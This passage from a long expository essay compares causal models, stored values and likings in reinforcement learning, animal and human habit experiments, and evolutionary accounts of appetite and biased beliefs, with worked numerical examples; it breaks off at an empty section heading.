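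The policy has a very short description, however, because "pay if digit H + 1 is 0" states it completely. An agent that can read binary digits needs almost no memory to follow it, but one that has to draw the policy as a graph needs millions of pieces.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, look for cases that depend less on the form of the representation. They point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers can represent the value functions that Zhu and colleagues proved hard for logic circuits, because the network's units sum their inputs and can therefore count.

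In one environment, the agent faces a logical formula, such as "(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)". It can give up at the start and receive 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables to true or false one by one, and receives 1 if the finished formula is true and 0 if it is false. The causal model only has to record each setting and check the formula at the end. But the best first step depends on whether any combination of settings makes the formula true. Determining this is the 3-SAT problem, and no known method is fast on every formula. With 50 variables there are more than a thousand trillion combinations. The optimal value and policy are therefore hard to compute, even for an agent with a small, perfect model.

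In another of their environments, only the value function is hard to represent. The agent evaluates a logic circuit one gate at a time and earns a reward if the final output is 1. Choosing a useful gate to evaluate next is simple, but knowing the value at the start requires knowing the output in advance. Feng and Zhong suggest that the model is generally easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the value function. The second part of this order can almost be proved, because an agent that has the optimal values can find the best action by comparing them. When there are few actions, the policy therefore can't be much harder to represent than the values.

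### How common the gap is

These environments come from researchers who were looking for a gap, so they don't show how often one occurs. Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 environments at random, with at most four straight pieces for each action and ten steps of planning. The optimal policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of them. A second method generated environments that fluctuated more, and the optimal policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of those.

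The evidence from simulated robots is mixed. Zhu and colleagues trained small neural networks to reproduce the next state, the reward and the optimal value in five simulated bodies, and the value was the hardest to fit in all of them. Feng and Zhong found the same in four bodies with networks of several sizes, and the policy was harder to fit than the model but easier than the value. But both teams took their "optimal" values from trained agents, which may have been imperfect. The model's task was also easier because it only had to predict one step ahead, and the next state of a moving body is usually close to the present one.

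Dong and colleagues looked for realistic tasks in which a sufficiently large network could not represent a good value function, but found none. On several robot tasks, an agent that learned values without planning eventually matched the best known performance. Adding a short planning stage helped it learn from less data but gave no lasting advantage. The size of the value function may therefore matter less in practice than the constructed examples suggest. It could still affect learning. Feng and Zhong argue that an agent needs less data when it chooses from a smaller set of candidate models.

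### Complicated worlds with simple values

The order of difficulty can also be reversed. Dong and colleagues note that part of the state may be arbitrarily hard to predict while the reward depends only on the rest. Feng and Zhong give the extreme case, an environment with complicated dynamics and no reward at all, and suspect that such cases are untypical. A milder version is surely common in nature. Most of what happens in a wood has no bearing on whether an animal should eat a berry, and a single number may be enough to represent much of what does.

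If a summary of nutritional knowledge fills thousands of pages, as Samuelson and Swinkels suggest, the first thousand alone would take about 24 million bits, at 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character. Likings for 50 foods, at 7 bits each, take 350 bits. This comparison overstates the model's size, because an animal could leave out everything in those pages that doesn't affect its choices. But even the berry model, with only one nutrient, takes more numbers than the liking does.

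The advantage shrinks if a food's value depends on the animal's condition. Suppose describing how the body uses nutrients takes 10,000 numbers, and each of the 50 foods takes one more number for each relevant nutrient. A table of likings needs a separate entry for each food under each combination of shortages, which makes 50 × 2^k entries if there are k nutrients the animal may lack.

| Nutrients that may be short | Entries in the table of likings | Numbers in the causal model |
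|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,050 |
| 4 | 800 | 10,200 |
| 7 | 6,400 | 10,350 |
| 8 | 12,800 | 10,400 |
| 12 | 204,800 | 10,600 |

The table of likings is smaller with up to seven nutrients, and the model is smaller with eight or more. The turning point would be different for other numbers, but in general the model's size depends on how complex the relevant part of the world is, and the table's size depends on how many situations need different values.

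If an animal can taste the nutrients, its sense of taste replaces the model's information about what each food contains, and its likings replace the 10,000 numbers about the body. If the nutrients' benefits simply add up, the animal needs only two numbers for each taste, one for when it lacks the nutrient and one for when it doesn't, or 16 numbers for eight nutrients.

### The time a small model takes to use

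An agent with a compact model still has to work out what to do. Dong and colleagues show how planning time can substitute for memory in their binary environment. If the agent plans k steps ahead with the model and then relies on a stored value function, a function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is enough for it to act optimally. Each extra step of planning halves the number of pieces but doubles the number of action sequences that an exhaustive search has to compare. For H = 20, planning ten steps ahead cuts the value function from about 2.1 million pieces to 2,048, but the search has to compare 1,024 sequences before every action.

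This compromise also worked in practice. In one of the random environments, the optimal value function had about 40,000 pieces. A network with 16,384 hidden units, trained to estimate values, did not find a nearly optimal policy even after a million trials. When the agent also planned three steps ahead, using a model learned from the same data, it came close to the best possible reward. Planning four steps ahead also greatly improved the performance of a simulated humanoid robot, but made little difference for simpler robots.

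Planning can also use up the memory that a compact model saves. In the lamp environment with 20 lamps, switching them all off can take ten moves. With 190 pairs to choose from at each move, there are about 6 × 10²² possible ten-move sequences. A planner can avoid repeating work by storing the value of each arrangement it evaluates. But the planner can reach 524,288 arrangements from any starting point, so in the worst case it has to store as many entries as the two-layer circuit needed to list the winning arrangements.

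An intermediate utility can save both memory and computation. Suppose the agent prefers states with more lamps off and looks only one move ahead. It will switch off two lit lamps whenever it can, and once all the lamps are off it will pick the same position twice, which changes nothing. This is optimal from every starting point. The agent's utility function is far simpler than the optimal value function because it doesn't encode whether the agent will succeed, which is the hard part and makes no difference to what the agent should do.

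Such a shortcut isn't always available. In the formula environment, if a quickly computed liking led a one-step agent to the right first move for every formula, it would also provide a fast way to solve 3-SAT. Unless such a method exists, the agent must either spend a long time planning on some formulas or sometimes choose wrongly.

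## What happens when the world or the goal changes

Likings, habits and stored values save an agent memory and computation, but only while conditions stay roughly as they were when the agent acquired them. Suppose eating a berry always takes time and energy that lower the animal's chance of survival by 0.05, as much as the snake under the bush did. As before, an animal with the full causal model eats the berry, because its chance of survival is 0.79 if it eats and 0.75 if it doesn't. An animal with a liking of 0.09 for berries also eats. Then the rest of the diet begins to supply the vitamin, and the chance of survival becomes 0.85 with the berry and 0.90 without it. The animal with the full model stops eating berries once it learns of the change, but the animal with the liking keeps eating them. If it eats them once a season, its chance of surviving ten seasons is 20%, compared with 35%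 if it stopped.

A liking for something closer to survival would have held up better. An animal might have a liking of 0.3 for having adequate vitamins, and a model that covers only the step from berries to vitamins. At first it eats berries, since they add 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to its expected utility. Once the rest of its diet supplies the vitamins, berries add nothing and it stops eating them. It would go wrong only if vitamins stopped mattering for survival.

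### Four kinds of change

An outcome's worth changes when it does the agent more or less good than before. In a mild season, for example, an animal without adequate vitamins might survive with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, so vitamins no longer help. An animal with the full model replaces one number and recalculates. An animal with stored derived values has to relearn the value of every action that leads to vitamins. A liking for berries does not change.

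A causal link changes when the same action leads to different results. If this year's berries raise the chance of adequate vitamins only to 0.6, eating gives 0.78 − 0.05 = 0.73, and the animal should leave them. Again, the full model needs one new number. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes that agents learning without a model have to relearn their policy when the environment's dynamics change.

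A new action may also appear. Suppose the animal discovers a root that raises the chance of adequate vitamins to 0.9 at the same cost of 0.05. The root's value is 0.87 − 0.05 = 0.82, which is higher than the berry's. An animal with a full model only has to learn how the root affects its vitamin level, because it already knows how vitamins affect survival. An animal with derived values has to learn the root's value from final outcomes, which takes far more trials. An animal that just likes berries has no reason to try the root unless the two share a taste it likes.

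If the final goal changes, the full model needs no new facts about the world. But every derived value becomes outdated, and every liking keeps directing the agent towards the old goal.

| Change | Full causal model | Stored derived values | Likings for particular actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome changes in worth | One number | Every action that leads to the outcome | Every liking for such an action |
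| A causal link changes | That link | Every action that works through the link | Every liking for such an action |
| A new action appears | Its immediate effects | Its value, from its final results | A new liking |
| The final goal changes | The utility of final outcomes | Every value | Every liking |

The table counts what each agent has to replace. It leaves out how the agent detects a change and the planning needed for a new calculation. The theorems linking robustness to causal models assume that the agent knows what has changed. A model cut down to suit one goal may also lack facts that a new goal requires.

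### Making a reward worthless

Psychologists can test which of these agents an animal resembles by changing the value of an outcome while the animal is doing something else. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the lever food and the others an equally strong aversion to the free food. They then returned the rats to the lever but delivered no food. Rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed it less than the others did.

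The test had to be run without food. If pressing had still produced pellets, a rat could have learned directly that pressing now led to something disgusting. Without pellets, to press less it had to combine two facts it had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that the food was now bad. A rat that had stored only a value for pressing would have kept pressing as before.

Longer training seemed to make rats keep pressing for food that had lost its value. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a later experiment by Adams. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. Psychologists call this insensitive behaviour a habit. It could come from an out-of-date derived value or from a link between the situation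 and the action that involves no value.

The amount of training is only part of the explanation. Rats that choose between two actions with different rewards stay sensitive to changes in the rewards' value after long training. Klossek and colleagues found a similar effect in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies to see clips from two cartoons. The experimenters then showed one cartoon repeatedly until it became boring. Children who had always chosen between both butterflies now preferred the butterfly that led to the other cartoon. Children who had seen one butterfly at a time showed no such preference, although they had watched about as many clips of each cartoon.

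Whether a habit forms also depends on how predictable the reward is. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments in which rats could earn food by pressing a lever only while a tone sounded. When they could earn food in only half of the tones, they had still not formed a habit after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, since they pressed less when the food lost its value. Other procedures produce habits after about 360 rewards. When the rats could earn food in every tone, they did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward is certain.

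Habits are also reversible. According to Bouton's review, an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action sensitive to its outcome again. The animal therefore seems to keep its knowledge of what the action leads to, even when it acts out of habit. Keeping this causal model is better for the animal than replacing it with a habit, but it takes more memory.

### Attempts to create habits in people

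In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training had the same effect on people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, for one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The group with three days of practice kept pressing for that snack.

Other laboratories have had great difficulty repeating this result. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues report five failed attempts to create habits through extra training, including two close copies of Tricomi's experiment. In one copy, with 64 participants, the one-day group pressed about 1,900 times on average and the three-day group about 8,600 times. After participants ate their fill of one snack, their pressing for it fell relative to their pressing for the other snack, by 0.66 presses per second in the one-day group and 0.84 in the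 three-day group. If anything, the three-day group responded more to the snack's loss of value, although the difference between the groups was not significant.

Four laboratories then ran a larger, preregistered test, and Pool, Gera and colleagues again found no effect of training (*Determining the effects of training duration*). But when they sorted the 306 participants by how much each had changed, 212 had changed little or not at all, including 68% of those with short training and 71% of those with long training. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task creates habits so quickly that most people have one after a day, so further training adds little.

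A rival explanation is that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it at once, so they might have been earning it for later. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that stood for money. After training, they told the 107 participants that one of these would now reduce their winnings. Of these participants, 66% clearly changed their behaviour, and the share was higher after three days of training (77%) than after one (56%). People who rated the devalued item as more pleasant tended to press for it more. The team found the same relationship, though weaker, in the data from the four laboratories.

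These results make it doubtful that most of Pool and colleagues' participants had formed habits, but they do not rule out the possibility. An announcement that gold now costs money is much harder to ignore than a full stomach, so it may prompt people to think about an action they would otherwise have performed automatically. In an exploratory analysis, Pool and colleagues also found that training produced habits in people with little anxiety and worry, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues looked for that pattern and did not find it.

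Tests that change the causal link between an action and its reward have been no better at detecting habits in people than tests that change the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test in which the action starts to prevent the reward it used to produce. A person acting from habit should keep doing it anyway, but the test did not detect habits.

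Practice does affect people's responses when they have to answer quickly. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with more practice leaned towards the well-practised set when they responded within about 0.5 to 1 second, but this effect had largely gone at 2.5 to 3 seconds. Laboratory training may also be too short. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form. The human evidence is consistent with people storing the results of practice, but a few thousand key presses rarely stop them from using what they know when they have a moment to think.

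### Telling planning from stored values

Devaluation experiments change a reward once. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a two-step task that changes rewards continually and lets researchers estimate how much each person plans. The person first chooses between two options, left and right. Left leads to a blue room with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a green one, and these probabilities are reversed for right. In each room the person chooses again, between options whose chances of giving a reward drift slowly.

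The unusual trials are the informative ones. Suppose a person chooses left, ends up in the green room by chance, and wins. An agent that stores only the value of its first choice will raise the value of left and choose it again. An agent with a causal model will raise the value of the green room and switch to right, because right is more likely to lead there. Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns. A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the room in the usual way.

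This does not show that people search through a full causal model. The links between the first choice and the rooms stay the same throughout, so an agent could do well by remembering where each choice usually leads and updating only what the rooms are worth.

### Remembering where things lead

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan described a precise form of that idea in 1993, called the successor representation. For each state s, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state from then on, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* writes this as

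M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ × I(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ],

where I is 1 if the agent is in state s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The rewards are a separate list, R. The value of a state is the sum of the rewards of the states that follow it, weighted by the expected visits:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′).

M can be derived from T, the table of probabilities of moving from one state to the next under the agent's present policy. The expected discounted rewards now, one step later, two steps later and so on add up to R + γTR + γ²T²R + …. *Reward Bases* shows that this sum factors into MR, where M = I + γT + γ²T² + … and I now stands for the identity matrix. When rewards change, an agent that has stored M can therefore work out its new values by multiplying M by the new R, without searching ahead. It can also learn M from experience, a row at a time, without storing T.

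Like a full model, the successor representation keeps causal knowledge separate from utility, but it stores the causal knowledge as a summary. With 20 states, it has 400 entries, compared with 20 in a table of derived values and 1,900 probabilities in the earlier example's full model, which has five actions in each state. The summary's weakness appears when a link changes.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experimental design that exposes it. Participants first see two sequences of pictures. Say A leads to B, then C, then a reward of 10, while D leads to E, then F, then a reward of 1. Participants next see new sequences that start from the middle pictures, B and E. In one condition, the experimenters swap the rewards, so that C now leads to a reward of 1 and F to a reward of 10. In the other, they swap the links, so that B leads to F and E leads to C, while the rewards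 of C and F stay the same. Finally, they ask participants whether they would rather start from A or D. The right answer is now D in both conditions.

| Agent | Choice after the rewards change | Choice after the links change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored derived values | A (wrong) | A (wrong) |
| Successor representation | D (right) | A (wrong) |
| Full causal model | D (right) | D (right) |

An agent that stores values has learned that A is worth 10 and keeps that number because it has not revisited A since. An agent that uses the successor representation has stored that A eventually leads to C, so when C's reward drops to 1, the agent's value for A also drops to 1. But when B starts leading to F, the agent's entry for A still points to C, because the agent updates that entry only when it passes through A again.

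People make similar mistakes. Ida Momennejad and colleagues found in 2017 that people adjust better to changed rewards than to changed links. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites their experiment as evidence that people have the predicted difficulty with links, and also with changes that call for a different policy later on. Suppose an animal can reach both figs and honey from a clearing but has always gone to the figs. Its stored expectation of reaching honey from the clearing is zero, so if honey becomes three times as valuable, the clearing's stored value doesn't rise, even though the animal could go to the honey instead.

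The pattern has another possible cause. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares the successor representation with a planner that has a full model but learns about rewards faster than about links. In its simulations, each new observation moves the planner's estimate of a reward 90% of the way to what it has just seen, but its estimate of a link only 30% of the way. In the picture example, this planner chooses D after one look at the swapped rewards. After one look at the swapped links, it still values A at 7.3 and D at 3.7, and it switches to D only after a second look. A planner with a complete model that learns slowly about links would therefore make the same kind of mistake, so we can't tell from the human results how people store what they know about links.

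### When to plan and when to use a stored value

An agent that has both a causal model and stored values needs a way to choose between them. In 2005 Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan proposed that it use whichever is more certain. A planner can learn a lot from little experience, because each observation improves its estimate of a link that matters to many actions. But planning far ahead requires shortcuts, which cause errors that further experience doesn't remove. A stored value takes more experience to learn but avoids these errors.

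Suppose, for illustration, that after n experiences the variance of the error is 1/n for a stored value and 0.02 + 0.1/n for a planned one. Planning is more accurate up to the 45th experience, and the stored value is more accurate after that. A shift like this would explain why Adams's rats stopped responding to the food's worth after long training. They had good reason to trust the stored value, and they had no evidence from the lever box that it was out of date. Bouton's finding may fit too, because a reward that comes only half the time leaves a stored value uncertain for longer.

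A second proposal, from *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, is that an agent should plan only if the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the rewards it could earn in the time planning takes. Stored values, by contrast, are available at once. Suppose an animal's stored values favour eating a berry by 0.04, but it thinks there is a 10% chance that its diet now supplies the vitamin, in which case leaving the berry would be better by 0.05. Planning would reveal whether this is true, and so improve the animal's choice by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 on average. If the animal would lose more than 0.005 in foraging rewards while it planned, it should eat without planning. This account also fits the finding that practice affects people's fast responses more than their slow ones.

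Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman tested whether people weigh the effort of planning against its benefits in this way. They pointed out that planning earns hardly any more than relying on stored values in Daw's two-step task, so people had little reason to plan. When the stakes were higher, people planned more in a version where planning did earn more, but not in the original task.

Researchers have judged these theories largely by whether they reproduce the effect of long training. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes that effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. This is much too confident for humans, because de Wit, Pool, Vázquez-Millán and their colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in them. A theory should lose some credit if it predicts that people form habits after three days of key-pressing. The finding that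 people plan more when planning brings more reward is better support for the general idea.

Arbitration can protect an agent from an out-of-date derived value because the agent can check that value against a plan. If a liking is out of date, though, arbitration offers no protection, since more careful planning will only help the agent satisfy that liking.

### Appetites from a hungrier past

The best-known example of an out-of-date utility is the human appetite. It is a case of evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that selection shaped in one environment does harm in another. *Obesity and Nature's Thumbprint* (Smith, 2002) models this with a population of rodents that sometimes face famine. Because a famine strikes the whole population at once, selection favours the type with the highest geometric mean number of offspring, which multiplies the results of successive seasons instead of adding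 them. Suppose good seasons and famines are equally common, and one type has 2.1 offspring in a good season and none in a famine, while another always has one. The first type has more offspring on average, 1.05 against 1, but a single famine wipes it out.

Let f be the fat an animal carries beyond what is useful in a good season, and let π be the chance of famine in the next one. If famines are rare, the best f is roughly the one that maximizes

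(offspring in a good season) × (offspring in a famine)^π.

Suppose that f units of extra fat multiply offspring in a good season by e^(−f²/100), that offspring in a famine are proportional to f, and that the chance of famine is π. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives −f/50 + π/f = 0, so the best f is √(50π). The best amount of extra fat is therefore 2 units when the chance of famine is 0.08 and 1 unit when it is 0.02.

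The animal does not know π, but it inherits a prior, which is a set of possible values and a probability for each. It also inherits feelings of hunger that lead it to eat as if it were solving this problem. Suppose the prior gives 0.02 and 0.08 a probability of one half each. The animal then expects a famine with probability 0.05 and carries about 1.6 units of fat. After fifty good seasons it has almost ruled out 0.08, so its estimate falls to 0.022 and its fat to about 1.06 units. The estimate will never drop below 0.02, however many good seasons follow, because the prior gives no probability to lower values. If the animal now lives in a laboratory where food never runs out, it should carry no extra fat, but it will always carry at least 1 unit.

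In Smith's account, people overeat partly because of what they want and partly because of an inherited belief that cannot fall far enough. Knowledge stored in a causal model adapts better than knowledge stored in a liking only if experience can change the model. A belief with a fixed minimum resists evidence just as a liking does, and an inherited liking that weakened after years of plenty would adapt better than such a belief.

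Smith also cites an experiment in which mice given a third of the food they would have eaten freely lived 45.1 months instead of 27.4. This suggests that appetite is a poor guide to health when food is unlimited, though living longer doesn't necessarily mean having more offspring. The model explains recent trends less well. Obesity among American adults rose from 12.8% in the early 1960s to 22.5% around 1990, but the country had been secure from famine long before that. Cheaper food and less physical work, which Smith also discusses, fit the timing better. The inherited appetite may explain why people gained weight in response to those changes.

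### When it is better not to adapt

An appetite that stays the same after fifty years without famine may still be useful. If famine has a one-in-fifty chance of striking each year, 36% of people will reach the age of fifty without having seen one. If they concluded that famine no longer happens, they would be wrong, and their own experience could not correct the mistake in time. Smith's model similarly implies that where famine is always possible, a mutant whose prior allowed for no risk of it would store too little fat after a run of good seasons, and its line would die out. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar point about the liking for a steak that is ready to eat.

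The strength of this defence depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose an animal cannot tell in advance whether its diet will supply the vitamin this season. If a fixed liking for berries lowers its survival by 0.05 when the diet is adequate and raises it by 0.04 when it is not, the liking is worth having only if the diet falls short in more than five seasons out of nine. For fat, suppose that carrying a reserve lowers survival by 0.01 in an ordinary season and raises it by 0.5 in a famine. The reserve is then worth carrying if famine comes more often than about once in 51 seasons. A stable liking therefore suits rare disasters such as famine better than small, frequent losses.

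## Whether an error in one part should be corrected in the other

If one part of a system is wrong and can't be repaired, the best setting for the other parts is usually not the one that would be best if everything worked. Economists call such arrangements second-best. For example, an inherited appetite can make up for an animal's ignorance of famine, and a designer's reward can make up for a machine's faulty model. Distorted beliefs can also make up for a bad utility function.

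### Distorted probabilities for a distorted utility function

People often treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, combines this error with a utility function for gains and losses. Each additional unit of gain adds less utility than the one before, and each additional unit of loss hurts less, so the function's graph is S-shaped. Herold and Netzer (2023), in *Second-best probability weighting*, argue that natural selection may have preserved the errors about probability because they offset the effect of the S-shape.

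In their model, a gamble brings a gain x with probability p and otherwise a loss y, both measured in expected offspring. Let q be the odds of a gain, p/(1 − p). A person should accept the gamble when px is at least (1 − p)y, which means when

q ≥ y/x.

But the person judges the amounts by a utility function v and perceives the odds as η(q), and so accepts when

η(q) ≥ v(y)/v(x).

The utility function distorts the right-hand side. If it cannot change, a matching distortion on the left may improve the person's choices.

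Suppose v is the square root, so a gain of 9 feels three times as good as a gain of 1, and a loss of 9 feels three times as bad as a loss of 1.

| | Long shot | Near-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gain and loss | 9 and 1 | 1 and 9 |
| Probability of the gain | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| True average result | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Expected utility with accurate probabilities | −0.2 (refuses, wrongly) | +0.2 (accepts, wrongly) |
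| Distorted probability of the gain | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Expected utility with distorted probabilities | +0.33 (accepts, rightly) | −0.33 (refuses, rightly) |

The distorted probabilities come from taking the square root of the odds, which turns 0.25 into 0.5 and 4 into 2. The person's rule becomes √q ≥ √(y/x), which holds exactly when q ≥ y/x, so the two errors cancel for every gamble of this kind.

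Other S-shaped functions produce the same pattern. When a gain is less likely than a loss, a gamble can break even only if the gain is larger. The function shrinks large amounts the most, so a person with accurate probabilities undervalues the gain and turns down some gambles worth taking. When a gain is more likely than a loss, the person accepts some gambles they should refuse. Herold and Netzer prove that if the function treats gains and losses alike, the best distortion raises odds below 1 and lowers odds above 1, whatever mix of gambles the person faces.

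The correction is complete only if v is a power of the amount, as the square root is. If v(z) = ln(1 + z), for example, a loss of 1 has 0.30 times the utility of a gain of 9, while a loss of 10 has 0.53 times the utility of a gain of 90. The person should accept either gamble if the odds are at least 1/9, but to do so they would have to perceive odds of 1/9 as 0.30 in the first gamble and 0.53 in the second. The best single distortion of the odds is therefore a compromise that leaves some mistakes uncorrected.

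Many people also weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If they weigh it 1.5 times as heavily and v is otherwise the square root, the perfect correction is to perceive odds of q as 1.5√q. They then see an even chance of winning as a 60% chance, and this optimism offsets their excessive dislike of losses.

These results are a reason not to teach people the true probabilities while changing nothing else, because the person in the table would start refusing good long shots. Correcting only the utility function would also do harm. Someone with accurate utilities who still took the square root of the odds would accept a 10% chance of gaining 4 against a 90% chance of losing 1, which loses 0.5 on average. This may be why selection has not removed both errors. Herold and Netzer cite the economist Jeffrey Ely's argument that evolution can get stuck with such patches, because small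 improvements to an existing design are much more likely than a redesign. They suggest that the utility function may have evolved first, when brains dealt mostly with simple choices, and the ability to handle explicit probabilities later.

If this account is right, people with more sharply curved utility functions should also distort probabilities more. The evidence for this is weak. From published estimates for 45 countries, Herold and Netzer calculate a correlation of 0.23 for gains and 0.02 for losses. Two studies, of 10 and 16 people, give correlations close to zero. Rival explanations also don't require a fault in the utility function. For example, people who perceive probabilities only roughly, and sensibly allow for this, would pull their estimates towards one half. The model shows that distorted probabilities could be useful to someone with an S-shaped utility function, but not that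 people have them for that reason.

### Whether unequal costs favour biased beliefs

Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, makes a broader claim. If one kind of mistake has regularly cost more than another, selection should favour a mind that leans towards the cheaper mistake. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, give the example of an animal that sees something that could be a snake or a stick. Sticks are nine times as common. Running from a stick costs 1 unit, while ignoring a snake may cost 50. The animal should run if

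P(what it sees | snake) / P(what it sees | stick) > (0.9/0.1) × (1/50) = 0.18.

It should therefore run even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like that. If the loss from ignoring a snake were also only 1, the threshold would be 9. Haselton and Nettle count any threshold below 1 as a bias towards believing there is a snake, and they use the theory to explain many apparent errors of judgement, from false alarms about danger to excessive optimism.

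McKay and Efferson (2010) object in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that this confuses what an animal believes with what it does. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", so by their definition an animal that runs believes in the snake. But at the threshold, the odds of a snake are 0.18 × 1/9 = 0.02, a probability of about 2%. At that probability, an animal that stays loses about 0.02 × 50 = 1 on average, as much as it would lose by running from a stick, so an animal that knew the probability exactly would be right to run if it were any higher.

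More generally, if one mistake is z times as costly as the other, an agent with accurate beliefs should guard against it whenever the chance of the dangerous state is above

1 / (1 + z).

This threshold is 0.5 when the costs are equal, 0.2 when z is 4 and 0.1 when z is 9, so a modest difference in costs has a large effect on behaviour. McKay and Efferson conclude that if error management theory claims only that agents should avoid the costlier mistake, it is a version of expected utility theory. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) illustrates this with a gamble that pays $10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses $1. A person who knows the exact odds should accept because the gamble is worth about $99 on average, even though they will nearly always lose a dollar.

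Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, similarly distinguish biases in outcomes from biases in cognition. They hold that only biases in cognition can be optimal, and that an evolutionary theory of these biases may have to analyse the constraints that the mechanisms behind behaviour impose.

If an animal's utilities already reflect how bad each mistake is, a biased belief makes its choices worse. Suppose the animal also multiplies the odds of a snake by 10. It will run when the true probability is just over 0.2%, although the average loss would be only 0.1 from staying and nearly 1 from running. The bias helps only if the utility function understates the danger. For example, an animal that minds both mistakes equally would run at the right times if it multiplied the odds by 50. Probability can be exchanged for utility in this way for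 any state the agent can't influence.

A biased belief can also spoil other decisions that depend on it. Haselton and Nettle cite experiments by John Neuhoff in which listeners judged sounds getting louder to be closer than equally distant sounds getting softer. They argue that it is better to be ready too early for an approaching object than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to estimate the arrival time correctly, and that how early to act is a separate question. Someone who expects a ball to arrive half a second sooner than it will may duck in time, but will close their hands too soon when trying to catch it. With an accurate estimate, they could allow extra time for ducking and none for catching.

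### Limits that bring back the case for biased beliefs

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, including Haselton, defend the theory in *The evolution of error* (2013). They accept that an agent able to estimate losses and probabilities accurately could manage its errors through cautious behaviour alone. They argue that real animals cannot do this, because they lack the information and the calculations are too demanding. A biased belief might also take fewer resources to build or run, allow a faster response, or use machinery the brain already has. Finally, it might be the best solution natural selection can reach, if every path to a better one passes through forms that survive less well.

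These limits explain why selection might favor a shortcut, but most of them do not show that the shortcut should be a biased belief. A strong fear of snakes could use as few resources and work as fast as a biased belief. The case for a biased belief depends on a limit that makes the utility function harder to adjust or prevents accurate beliefs.

A limited range of feeling would be a limit of the first sort. Suppose an animal's greatest possible fear is only ten times as strong as its dislike of running from a stick. It will run when the chance of a snake is above 1 in 10, although it should run when the chance is above 1 in 50. Since its fear can't grow stronger, it would do better to overestimate the chance fivefold.

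In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) derive a different false belief from the same kind of limit. As in Rayo and Becker's model of happiness, the scale of feeling has to shift as a person's prospects change, here after each major choice. If people foresaw the shift, it would distort that choice, so selection favors people who choose without expecting their feelings to adjust. This would explain why people expect to be much happier in California, although those who live there are no happier than anyone else.

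The second sort of limit affects beliefs directly. McKay and Efferson suggest that the brain circuits needed for accurate inference may require too many resources. If an animal is bound to misjudge arrival times, it is better off expecting arrivals too early than too late. But this bias is useful only if the animal is also unable to allow for its own errors. An animal with poor evidence that knew how uncertain its estimate was could act sooner without biasing the estimate. Alternatively, one general-purpose system may handle many kinds of judgement, so that improving one makes others worse. McKay and Efferson point out that this is hard to reconcile with the view, common among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind consists of specialized parts, because selection could tune such parts separately.

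Slow learning can have a similar effect. In a model of people who repeatedly invest in a shared project, *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* finds that individuals learn what their investments earn them directly, but not how their partners will respond to what they reveal about themselves. Evolution can then correct for what they fail to learn by changing their rewards, although the paper describes the effect of this change as a bias in how they perceive their own quality.

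It is uncertain how often people have such beliefs. McKay and Efferson regard a 1982 study by Antonia Abbey as some of the better evidence. Hidden observers watched men and women talk in pairs, and the male observers rated the women's sexual interest higher than the female observers did. They had all seen the same conversations, so they could not all have been right, though the men and women may have drawn on different past experience. Efferson and colleagues tested another proposed bias, a tendency to attribute events to an agent. In their experiment, people made more of one kind of mistake when the other kind had worse consequences, but a prompt meant to activate the bias had no detectable effect on their choices. The prompt may have been too weak, so the result does not rule out the bias, but it does show that unequal consequences can change behaviour without one.

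### Counting the same evidence twice

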